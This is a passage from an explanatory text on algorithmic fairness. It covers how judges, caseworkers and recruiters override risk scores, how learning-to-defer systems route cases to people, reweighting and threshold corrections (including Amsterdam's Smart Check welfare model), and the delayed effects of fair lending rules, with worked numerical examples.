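Employers, courts and welfare agencies often leave the final decision to a member of staff, who sees a score or a recommendation and may override it. That person can make the outcome fairer or less fair than it would be if the score alone decided it. A judge may know that a defendant missed a court date because she was in hospital, while the software has only a record that she failed to appear. But a judge may want stronger evidence before releasing members of one group, or follow lenient recommendations more often for one group than for another. A judge who follows every recommendation passes on any errors the software makes.

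### How overrides change the error rates

Suppose a tool recommends either release or cash bail. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each, and in each group 300 would miss court or commit a crime if released. The tool recommends bail for 60 percent of those 300 and 20 percent of the other 700. Because these rates and the base rates are the same in both groups, the tool satisfies equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity.

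Judges follow every recommendation to set bail. They override 10 percent of the recommendations to release members of A and 30 percent of the recommendations to release members of B, and they pick these cases no better than at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 680 | 680 |
| Judges set bail anyway | 68 | 204 |
| Judges release | 612 | 476 |
| Share of harmless defendants who get bail | 28% | 44% |
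| Share of other defendants who get bail | 64% | 72% |

The impact ratio for release is now 0.78, and a harmless defendant from B is much more likely to face bail than one from A. An auditor who tested only the tool would find neither disparity.

In general, if s is the tool's false positive rate, h is the share of its harsh recommendations that judges override, and l is the share of its lenient ones that they override, the final false positive rate is

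s × (1 − h) + (1 − s) × l

with h and l measured among the harmless defendants. For group B this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.44. The tool recommends release for four in five harmless defendants, so overriding a given share of lenient recommendations has four times the effect of overriding the same share of harsh ones.

Overrides can also correct a tool's unequal error rates. Suppose a tool recommended bail for 30 percent of the harmless defendants in group B and 20 percent of those in group A. If judges recognised and overrode a third of the mistakes about group B, both rates would be 20 percent.

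### Lay people and risk scores

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how people respond to a score when they know the defendant's race. In June 2018, Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released. About half the participants also saw predictions from a roughly calibrated model that used neither race nor sex.

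For each defendant, let c be the average estimate without the model, t the average estimate with it, and r the model's own prediction. The model's influence is

(t − c) / (r − c)

which is 0 if people ignored the prediction and 1 if they adopted it. When the prediction was lower than people's unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The effect on any one estimate is small. If people would have said 30 percent and the model said 40, they would move to 36.8 percent for a Black defendant and 35.4 percent for a white one.

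Participants also went above the model's prediction more often for Black defendants (30 percent of the time) than for white defendants (22 percent). Green and Chen found no significant link between race itself and how participants departed from the model once they accounted for other characteristics. Participants were reacting to prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The model's prediction already largely reflected those records.

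Even so, the predictions lowered participants' false positive rate from 17.7 to 14.8 percent. The model's own rate was 10.1 percent, and participants closed about 39 percent of the gap for both races. They could not tell how accurate the model was, and those who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse. None of them was a judge, though, or was accountable for a decision.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) add that a score may lead officials to give more weight to risk and less to other values. If so, a more accurate estimate of risk would not guarantee a better decision.

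### One recommendation and many judges

In 2011 Kentucky's courts used a pretrial tool that gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and a court officer told the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June of that year a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90 percent of cases. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

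In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared about 142,000 decisions from before and after the law, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the control group. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were then 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, due only to differences in risk scores.

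Most of the racial difference in the law's effect reflected differences between judges. Once Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their behaviour less.

A gap of this kind can arise even if every judge treats both groups alike. Suppose the tool recommends release for every defendant in two counties. The judge in one county hears 900 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and follows 80 percent of the recommendations for both groups. The judge in the other hears 100 from A and 900 from B, and follows 50 percent for both. Across the two counties, 77 percent of A and 53 percent of B are released without money bail, although an audit of either judge alone would find equal treatment.

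Albright attributes the overall rise in leniency to recommendations protecting judges from blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when a released defendant causes trouble. If a judge gives the blame for a bad release five times as much weight as the drawbacks of setting bail, the judge will set bail when the risk is above 20 percent. Halving the blame raises that threshold to 40 percent, and cutting it by a fifth raises it to only 25 percent, although the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant. Recommendations may have offered less political protection in racially mixed counties, but Albright also considers other explanations, such as judges' experience and past results.

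A later version of the paper, Albright (2025), lowers the estimated effect on cases near the cutoff from a 50 percent increase in lenient bail to an increase of between 30 and 40 percent. The law had also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in about 80 percent of cases. The main text of that version does not report results by race, so the racial findings come from the 2024 analysis.

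Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that adopting a risk score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. According to Albright, their results also suggest that judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

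The Kentucky estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else changed differently for high-risk defendants when the law took effect. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, avoided this problem with a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses criminal history and age, for every case, but gave it and a recommendation to the judge only if the case number was even. The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the preliminary results cover 1,891 people from its first 12 months.

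The main lenient decision was a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no money. These are the shares who received one, calculated from the published counts:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% of 196 | 83.8% of 204 |
| Men | 73.6% of 747 | 71.8% of 744 |
| White | 76.6% of 496 | 75.0% of 507 |
| Non-white | 72.7% of 447 | 73.7% of 441 |

The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12.0 percentage points. That change is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance, and Imai and colleagues call their evidence on sex suggestive. They found little effect on racial differences. The gap between white and non-white defendants narrowed from 3.9 to 1.3 points, which could also be chance.

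Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same trial to measure how far judges followed the tool. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5 percent of cases, while judges who did not see it still made the decision the tool would have recommended in 69.9 percent. A court that recorded only how often judges agreed with the tool would have greatly overestimated its influence.

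The trial also offers a way around the problem of selective labels, which here affects people who got cash bail. Because the assignment was random, the share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond is the same, on average, with and without the PSA. Every extra well-behaved person who gets a signature bond therefore means one fewer on whom a judge wrongly imposed cash bail. As shares of all defendants,

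change in error rate = change in (signature bond and new crime) − change in (signature bond and no new crime)

With the PSA, the share of defendants who got a signature bond and committed a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent, and the share who got one and committed no new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent. The error rate therefore fell by less than two percentage points, well within the range of chance. With enough cases, a court could repeat this calculation for each racial group to learn whether a tool improves the accuracy of decisions more for one group than for another, though the error rates themselves would remain unknown.

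Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Green and Chen found the opposite with lay people. The judges may have been better at the task, but they also had more information, including a police account of the arrest and sometimes details of the defendant's job and family.

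### Child-welfare workers who overrode the tool

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied what happened when a fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. They found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though the screen did not show which scores were wrong.

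Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and interviewed staff. They reported in 2022 that the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9 percent. Staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things the tool could not take into account. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) likewise describes these workers as reducing racial bias by overriding erroneous decisions. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports that the main result held in updated data from the county.

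The county never let the tool decide alone, so the 20 percent figure comes from a simulation. A smaller gap in investigation rates also does not show that staff chose the right families, because investigating families at random would close the gap too. The evidence from the faulty scores helps here because it suggests that staff could recognise some mistakes.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment elsewhere in child protection in which access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. The paper suggests that the score may have prompted staff to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The experiment compared staff decisions with and without a tool, so its result doesn't contradict the finding that Allegheny's staff made less disparate decisions than the tool alone would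 have.

### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Employers that use AI to screen applicants often rely on a human check. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 participants screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. With no recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI moderately favoured either group, participants did too. When the bias was severe, they followed its picks about 90 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). HR Dive reported that bias was 13 percent lower among participants who first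 took a test of their own unconscious associations.

Wilson and colleagues chose the size of the bias in their experiment, so it does not show how biased real products are. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models as résumé screeners, using over 24,000 pairs of applications per model. A model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no statistically significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. These gaps are far smaller than a severe preference, but Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would not reliably correct a bias in either direction.

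Professionals don't seem to be much better at this. European Commission researchers ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were equally likely to follow both. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the advice, so they were not simply obeying the AI. Replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025).

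*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It measures how equitably recruiters shortlist men and women, on a scale where higher scores are fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest selections seem to have come from manual searches by recruiters who had already reviewed the recommendations, perhaps because they were making up for an unbalanced list.

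### Models that pass cases to a person

A system can also choose which cases a person sees. In "rejection learning", a model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", which also accounts for that person's likely mistakes. In its simplest form, the model passes on a case when the person's expected error is lower than its own.

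Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. The model's predictions are uncertain for 200 cases in group A and 400 in group B. It gets 30 percent of these wrong and 5 percent of the rest. The reviewer would get 10 percent of A's uncertain cases wrong and 40 percent of B's.

| | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 10% | 15% | 250 |
| The reviewer gets every uncertain case | 6% | 19% | 250 |
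| The reviewer gets only A's uncertain cases | 6% | 15% | 210 |
| A second reviewer, wrong 10% of the time, gets B's | 6% | 7% | 130 |

Sending every uncertain case to the reviewer leaves the number of errors unchanged but moves 40 of them from A to B. Learning to defer avoids this by keeping B's cases away from a reviewer who handles them badly. Nobody is then worse off than with the model alone, but the gap between the groups still widens from 5 points to 9. A developer who wants to narrow it has to include fairness in the training objective or find a better reviewer for B.

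Madras and colleagues built fairness into their method, and in their experiments deferring some cases to users made systems more accurate and less biased, even when those users were biased or inconsistent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that several later methods leave fairness out, and warns that deferral can then make existing bias worse. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes systems that choose among several reviewers and can learn not to send certain cases to a reviewer who treats a group unfairly.

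All this requires knowing each reviewer's error rate for each group, which requires correct labels for the cases they review. Those error rates may also change once the system is running. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that standard methods can pass reviewers a disproportionate number of cases from the rarer classes (rarer answers such as "fraud", not minority social groups). In their experiment with 226 people, lopsided sets of cases could trigger biases that led to worse decisions. A developer who measured reviewers on an ordinary mix of cases could therefore underestimate their errors on the cases the model passes to them.

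### Human oversight as a safeguard

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. The studies above suggest that oversight will sometimes help. Staff in Allegheny and judges in Wisconsin, who had information their tools lacked, did better in some respects than the tools alone would have. But participants in the résumé experiment mostly copied a biased recommendation, and the European professionals did not distinguish fair from discriminatory advice. Relevant information seems to matter more than formal authority to override, although the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

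Oversight also has purposes that error rates do not measure. The legal article *Better Together* connects it with accountability, empathy and freedom from discrimination. An applicant may reasonably want someone to listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

It is less clear which standard of fairness the overseer should apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a recruiter overseeing a hiring system would not be bound by the statistical measure the system's provider chose, and would have to consider EU non-discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context and intuition than on statistics. A recruiter could therefore be right to override a model that passes the provider's test, but would have little guidance on when to do so.

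A recruiter who sees one applicant at a time will also struggle to notice a difference between groups. Suppose a model recommends 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 8 of 20 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. A model that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of being recommended would favour A by at least two recommendations about 32 percent of the time, so even a careful recruiter could not tell from these 40 applicants whether the model was biased.

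*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work of overseeing a system among several people. In its hiring example, a manager judges whether the system is suitable for each applicant, a technician monitors its results for whole groups, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems concern fairness. The technician would also need the managers' final decisions, because the system's results alone would not show whether managers were overriding it more often for one group.

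## Correcting a model and then deploying it

A developer who finds that a model treats two groups differently can change its training data, its training objective, or the thresholds that turn its scores into decisions. Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. A corrected model may pass a fairness test in development and fail it after deployment, because the people it scores in use can differ from those in the test.

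### Data, objective or thresholds

In pre-processing, developers add, remove, relabel or weight training cases. In-processing adds a penalty for unfairness to the usual penalty for errors. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, write the combined objective as

(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness

and training looks for the model that makes this sum as small as possible. When λ is 0, only errors count, and when it is 1, only fairness does. In another version, called adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and the first model pays a penalty whenever the guess is right.

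Post-processing adjusts a model's output without changing the model, usually by giving each group its own threshold. Meta's system for housing ads is similar, since it adjusts bids after the model makes its predictions.

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. An employer that rents a model from a vendor can't retrain it but can move its own cutoff. However, using separate cutoffs for different groups requires the employer to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and it may count as disparate treatment. The other two methods can limit the use of group membership to training.

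### Reweighting step by step

Reweighting, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed in 2012, is a simple form of pre-processing. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 past welfare investigations, 500 of people with a Western nationality and 500 of people with a non-Western one. Investigators found a problem in 200 of the Western cases and 300 of the non-Western ones.

1. Work out how many cases each combination of nationality and result would contain if the two were unrelated. Half of all investigations found a problem, so each combination would contain 250 cases.
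2. Divide that number by the actual number to get a weight.
3. Train the model as usual, but multiply the penalty for each error by the weight of the case.

| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

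In symbols, the weight for group a and label y is

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Training now penalizes wrongly flagging a harmless non-Western applicant 1.5 times as heavily as wrongly flagging a harmless Western one. Nationality by itself no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so features that only reveal nationality are less useful to the model.

This doesn't guarantee equal results. If people with many past addresses have more problems in both groups, and non-Western applicants have moved more often, the model will still flag non-Western applicants at a higher rate. The weights are also the same whether the original difference was real or came from prejudiced investigators. If it was real, the corrected model will tend to underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in the other.

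*Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) tested reweighting on the Adult and COMPAS data. How much it helped depended on the type of model and the protected attribute. A bias against the disadvantaged group remained on some measures.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had reason to be careful because of a scandal over childcare benefits. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud, nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations, and the government resigned in 2021.

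In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

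The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. There, one employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, a second carried it out, and someone from another department made the final decision, according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register.

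Several bodies approved the project, including the consulting firm Deloitte. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, told the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city used an unusual measure of fairness, the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The false positive rate divides by the number of harmless people only. The figures for the original model come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which sent its tests to the city to run on the real data.

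| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of harmless people in the group, so these figures imply that 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch applicants were labeled "investigation worthy". With those base rates, equal false positive shares would not mean equal treatment of harmless people. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70 percent, 34 percent of harmless non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged, compared with 26 percent of harmless Dutch applicants.

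Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers did the opposite, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

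The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, changing the weights in the same directions as in the example above. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. The city did not try to correct any other difference, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women.

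The city said in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register.) This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

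Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The city executive had written to the city's audit office the month before, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and promised that high-risk algorithms would need the executive's approval.

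### What could have reversed the bias

One problem is well documented. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. A model trained on such data will overestimate everyone's risk. If the cases of each kind were otherwise typical, the real odds for an applicant are the odds implied by the score multiplied by the real odds for the whole population and divided by the odds in the training data. With 50 percent in training and 7 percent in reality, a score of 0.56 gives

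(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

which is a probability of about 9 percent. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The calculation is rough, because the share that caseworkers flag is not the share that deserves investigation, but it agrees with Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the threshold was too low.

That accounts for the excess investigations, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model now favoured different groups. There are only conjectures about the reason for that change.

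The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. If the original gap between nationalities came partly from the choice of past cases, weights that removed it in the tests could have created the opposite gap in the pilot. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had never reweighted by sex, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those from a year or two earlier in ways that changed which groups had harmless applications that looked suspicious. Or the standard for counting a flag as wrong may have shifted. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, and the investigators' findings had consequences in the pilot but not in the earlier test. If investigators were more willing to find fault with men's applications, fewer flags on men would count as wrong.

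The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women, compared with 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the rate for men was 20 percent, that probability would fall to about 4 percent. The records also leave some uncertainty because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran the analysis.

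### Whether closing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports also found that as reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongly flagged applicants, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. It overstates the impossibility theorems when it describes this result as mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ. The theorems rule out perfect equality on all these measures at once, but all the gaps can still shrink together.

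Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in A and 200 in B deserve an investigation. A city replaces an outdated income register with an accurate one and retrains its model.

| | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 100 | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 | 50 | 40 |
| Share of the group flagged | 60% | 26% | 45% | 20% |
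| False positive rate | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 62% | 11% | 20% |

The gap in flagging narrows from 34 points to 25, the gap in false positive rates from 20 to 5, and the gap in wrong flags from 28 to 9.

Reweighting gives a model no new information about anyone, so it often produces the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports observed. An agency that can improve its records has a better chance of improving the model without a loss elsewhere, but a city that assumes such losses are unavoidable may not try.

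### Threshold corrections on eight datasets

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested threshold corrections on data from areas including criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Its author trained up to three types of model for each of eight evaluations, giving 21 combinations of model and dataset, and then used Fairlearn, a free software package, to choose thresholds that would bring the groups' selection rates together. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started with a gap below 5 points.

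Most of the failures at the high end came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data had one Native American defendant, so that group's selection rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. Among groups of at least 30 people, the correction narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. The remaining failure involved a model that had almost memorised its training data. Choosing thresholds on that data widened the gap from 24 to 36 points, but choosing them on records outside the training data cut it to less than 1 point.

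The clearest success was a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The correction raised the impact ratio between minority and majority graduates from 0.64 to 0.96. (Two of the eight evaluations used this dataset, so it counts for 5 of the 14 combinations.)

A correction can also improve the ratio and still be a bad one. One model for the company Lending Club predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but the corrected model predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4 percent. Only 20 percent actually defaulted. A lender that used those predictions would turn away far more people at every income. Some of the increase may come from the settings of Fairlearn, the correction software, which was also balancing the accuracy of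 default and repayment predictions. The original model had not done this.

These tests used existing datasets, so no corrected model faced a real change in population. The author simulated a changed population and tried a monitoring method called CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. The monitor counted any part of a gap above 11 points. If the gap stays at 14 points, each check adds 3, and the alarm sounds on the fourth check, when the total passes 10. This catches a small, lasting problem that someone looking at one month's figures might dismiss. It also flagged nine of the corrected models within two checks of their simulated deployment, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points.

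### Loans that lower credit scores

Decisions can also change the people they concern. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of lending in which borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. If ρ is an applicant's chance of repaying,

expected change in score = ρ × rise − (1 − ρ) × fall

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and raises the borrower's score by 50 points, while a default costs the bank €4,000 and lowers the score by 100 points. Lending is profitable when the probability of repayment, ρ, is above 80 percent, and it raises the applicant's score on average when ρ is above 67 percent. A bank that only wants profit will therefore refuse some people whose scores a loan would raise on average, but it will not lower any group's average score.

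Suppose there are 9,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 60 percent have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 40 percent chance. In group B, 10 percent have a 90 percent chance, 20 percent have a 70 percent chance and the rest have a 40 percent chance.

| The bank's policy | Share of B that gets a loan | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10% | +3.5 |
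| Lend in B to everyone whom a loan would help | 30% | +4.5 |
| Maximum profit under demographic parity | 60% | −7.5 |
| Maximum profit under equal opportunity | 71% | −11.8 |

The bank could satisfy parity by lending to only 10 percent of each group, but it would give up too much profit from A, which is nine times as large. So it lends to 60 percent of both and accepts the defaults in B. Equal opportunity does even more harm here, because many people in B who would repay are in the riskiest category, and the bank can't tell them from those who wouldn't. But Liu and colleagues prove that in other cases parity lowers a group's scores and equal opportunity does not, and that either criterion can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline.

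The outcome curve plots the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans. For group B, the curve rises until the bank lends to 30 percent of the group, then falls, and drops below zero at about 41 percent. Increasing lending therefore helps the group if the increase is modest but hurts it if the increase is large.

The result comes from a model of a single round of lending. It assumes that the score means the same thing in both groups and that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. If being refused made people worse off, for instance because they turned to more expensive lenders, extra lending would look better. The harm also shrinks if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying. If the people in B who seem to have a 40 percent chance of repaying really have a 70 percent chance, lending to 60 percent of the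 group raises its average score by 6 points.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank, or its regulator, could aim directly for higher credit scores and limit how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, this would mean lending to the 30 percent. But the bank would have to know how loans affect people, and a credit score is only a proxy for their welfare.

Later research on repeated decisions is more favourable to fairness criteria. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds of lending with data on 301,526 credit scores. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but both groups eventually ended up better off than they started. The outcome depended on the task and the starting conditions.

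Valdrighi and colleagues asked when choosing a larger λ in the objective above would leave a bank better off after its decisions have changed its customers. If fairness means improving the position of the worst-off group, enough weight on fairness can benefit both the bank and the applicants, provided that disadvantaged people at the bank's break-even point become less costly customers if they receive a loan than if they are refused. In the example, the break-even point is 80 percent, and a borrower there gains 20 points on average, so lending slightly beyond it would give the bank better customers in the next round. If fairness means equal outcomes, the bank may also reduce lending to the advantaged group, so it benefits only if its gains on one group exceed its losses on the other.

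They also warn about measuring success by accuracy. A person who is almost certain to default is easy to classify, so a bank's error rate can fall because its loans have ruined people's credit.

Feedback can also corrupt the records, as in predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other 10. Each day, the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, where it records 10 offences. After 30 days, the totals will be 311 and 10. A developer who retrained a model on those figures would find strong evidence for a difference that doesn't exist.

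### Finding the cause before choosing the correction

In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) argue that developers too often pick a fairness metric and force the finished model to meet it. They recommend a "pipeline-aware" approach, in which developers review the series of choices behind the model, from defining the problem and collecting data to training, testing and use. Developers list the choices that might have caused a disparity, try alternatives to the most likely ones, and test the model again. For Smart Check, this might have meant looking first at the labels and at how the past cases came to be investigated.

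The healthcare software that predicted cost is the standard example. Its developers could have set a lower threshold for Black patients, but the model would still have ranked patients by spending. Changing the prediction target removed most of the disparity.

The form of a model's target can matter as much as its subject. Suppose one taxpayer has a 60 percent chance of having underpaid by $1,000, and another has a 20 percent chance of having underpaid by $100,000. A model that predicts whether people underpaid will select the first for an audit. A model that predicts the amount will select the second, whose expected underpayment is $20,000 compared with $600. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, 2022) used American tax records from 2010 to 2014, including random audits, which avoid the problem of selective labels. It found that, among models that predict whether people underpaid,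 more flexible ones shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Equalising error rates afterwards would not address the reason for that shift.

Black and colleagues describe another correction at the source, in machine translation. Some languages got worse translations because the software represented their words as longer sequences, and splitting text into smaller pieces reduced the gap in quality.

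Finding the cause is difficult, though. Black and colleagues describe a class exercise with 37 graduate students who had all studied machine learning. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, teams had half an hour to explain a harm in a field of their choice and propose a remedy. One team attributed bias against Black families in child-welfare scores to the software having only three racial categories, though it is unclear how that would raise those families' scores. Other teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. The students had little time, but professional developers also have few tools to help them find causes. Black and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 papers on fairness and found that research concentrated on model training. They found no tool that shows developers how filling in or dropping incomplete records affects fairness.

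In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model, which used information about applicants' education. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, and that the gap was large enough to matter legally. Under American law, a company may then have to adopt a less discriminatory model if one performs about as well.

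The investigators rejected the standard fairness corrections, partly because some of them use race to change a model's decisions. Instead, they built models from many combinations of the existing features and used race only to compare the results. One of these models had a smaller racial disparity and was somewhat less accurate, but the firm considered the loss of accuracy acceptable. The search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model by the end.

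## Auditing the whole system

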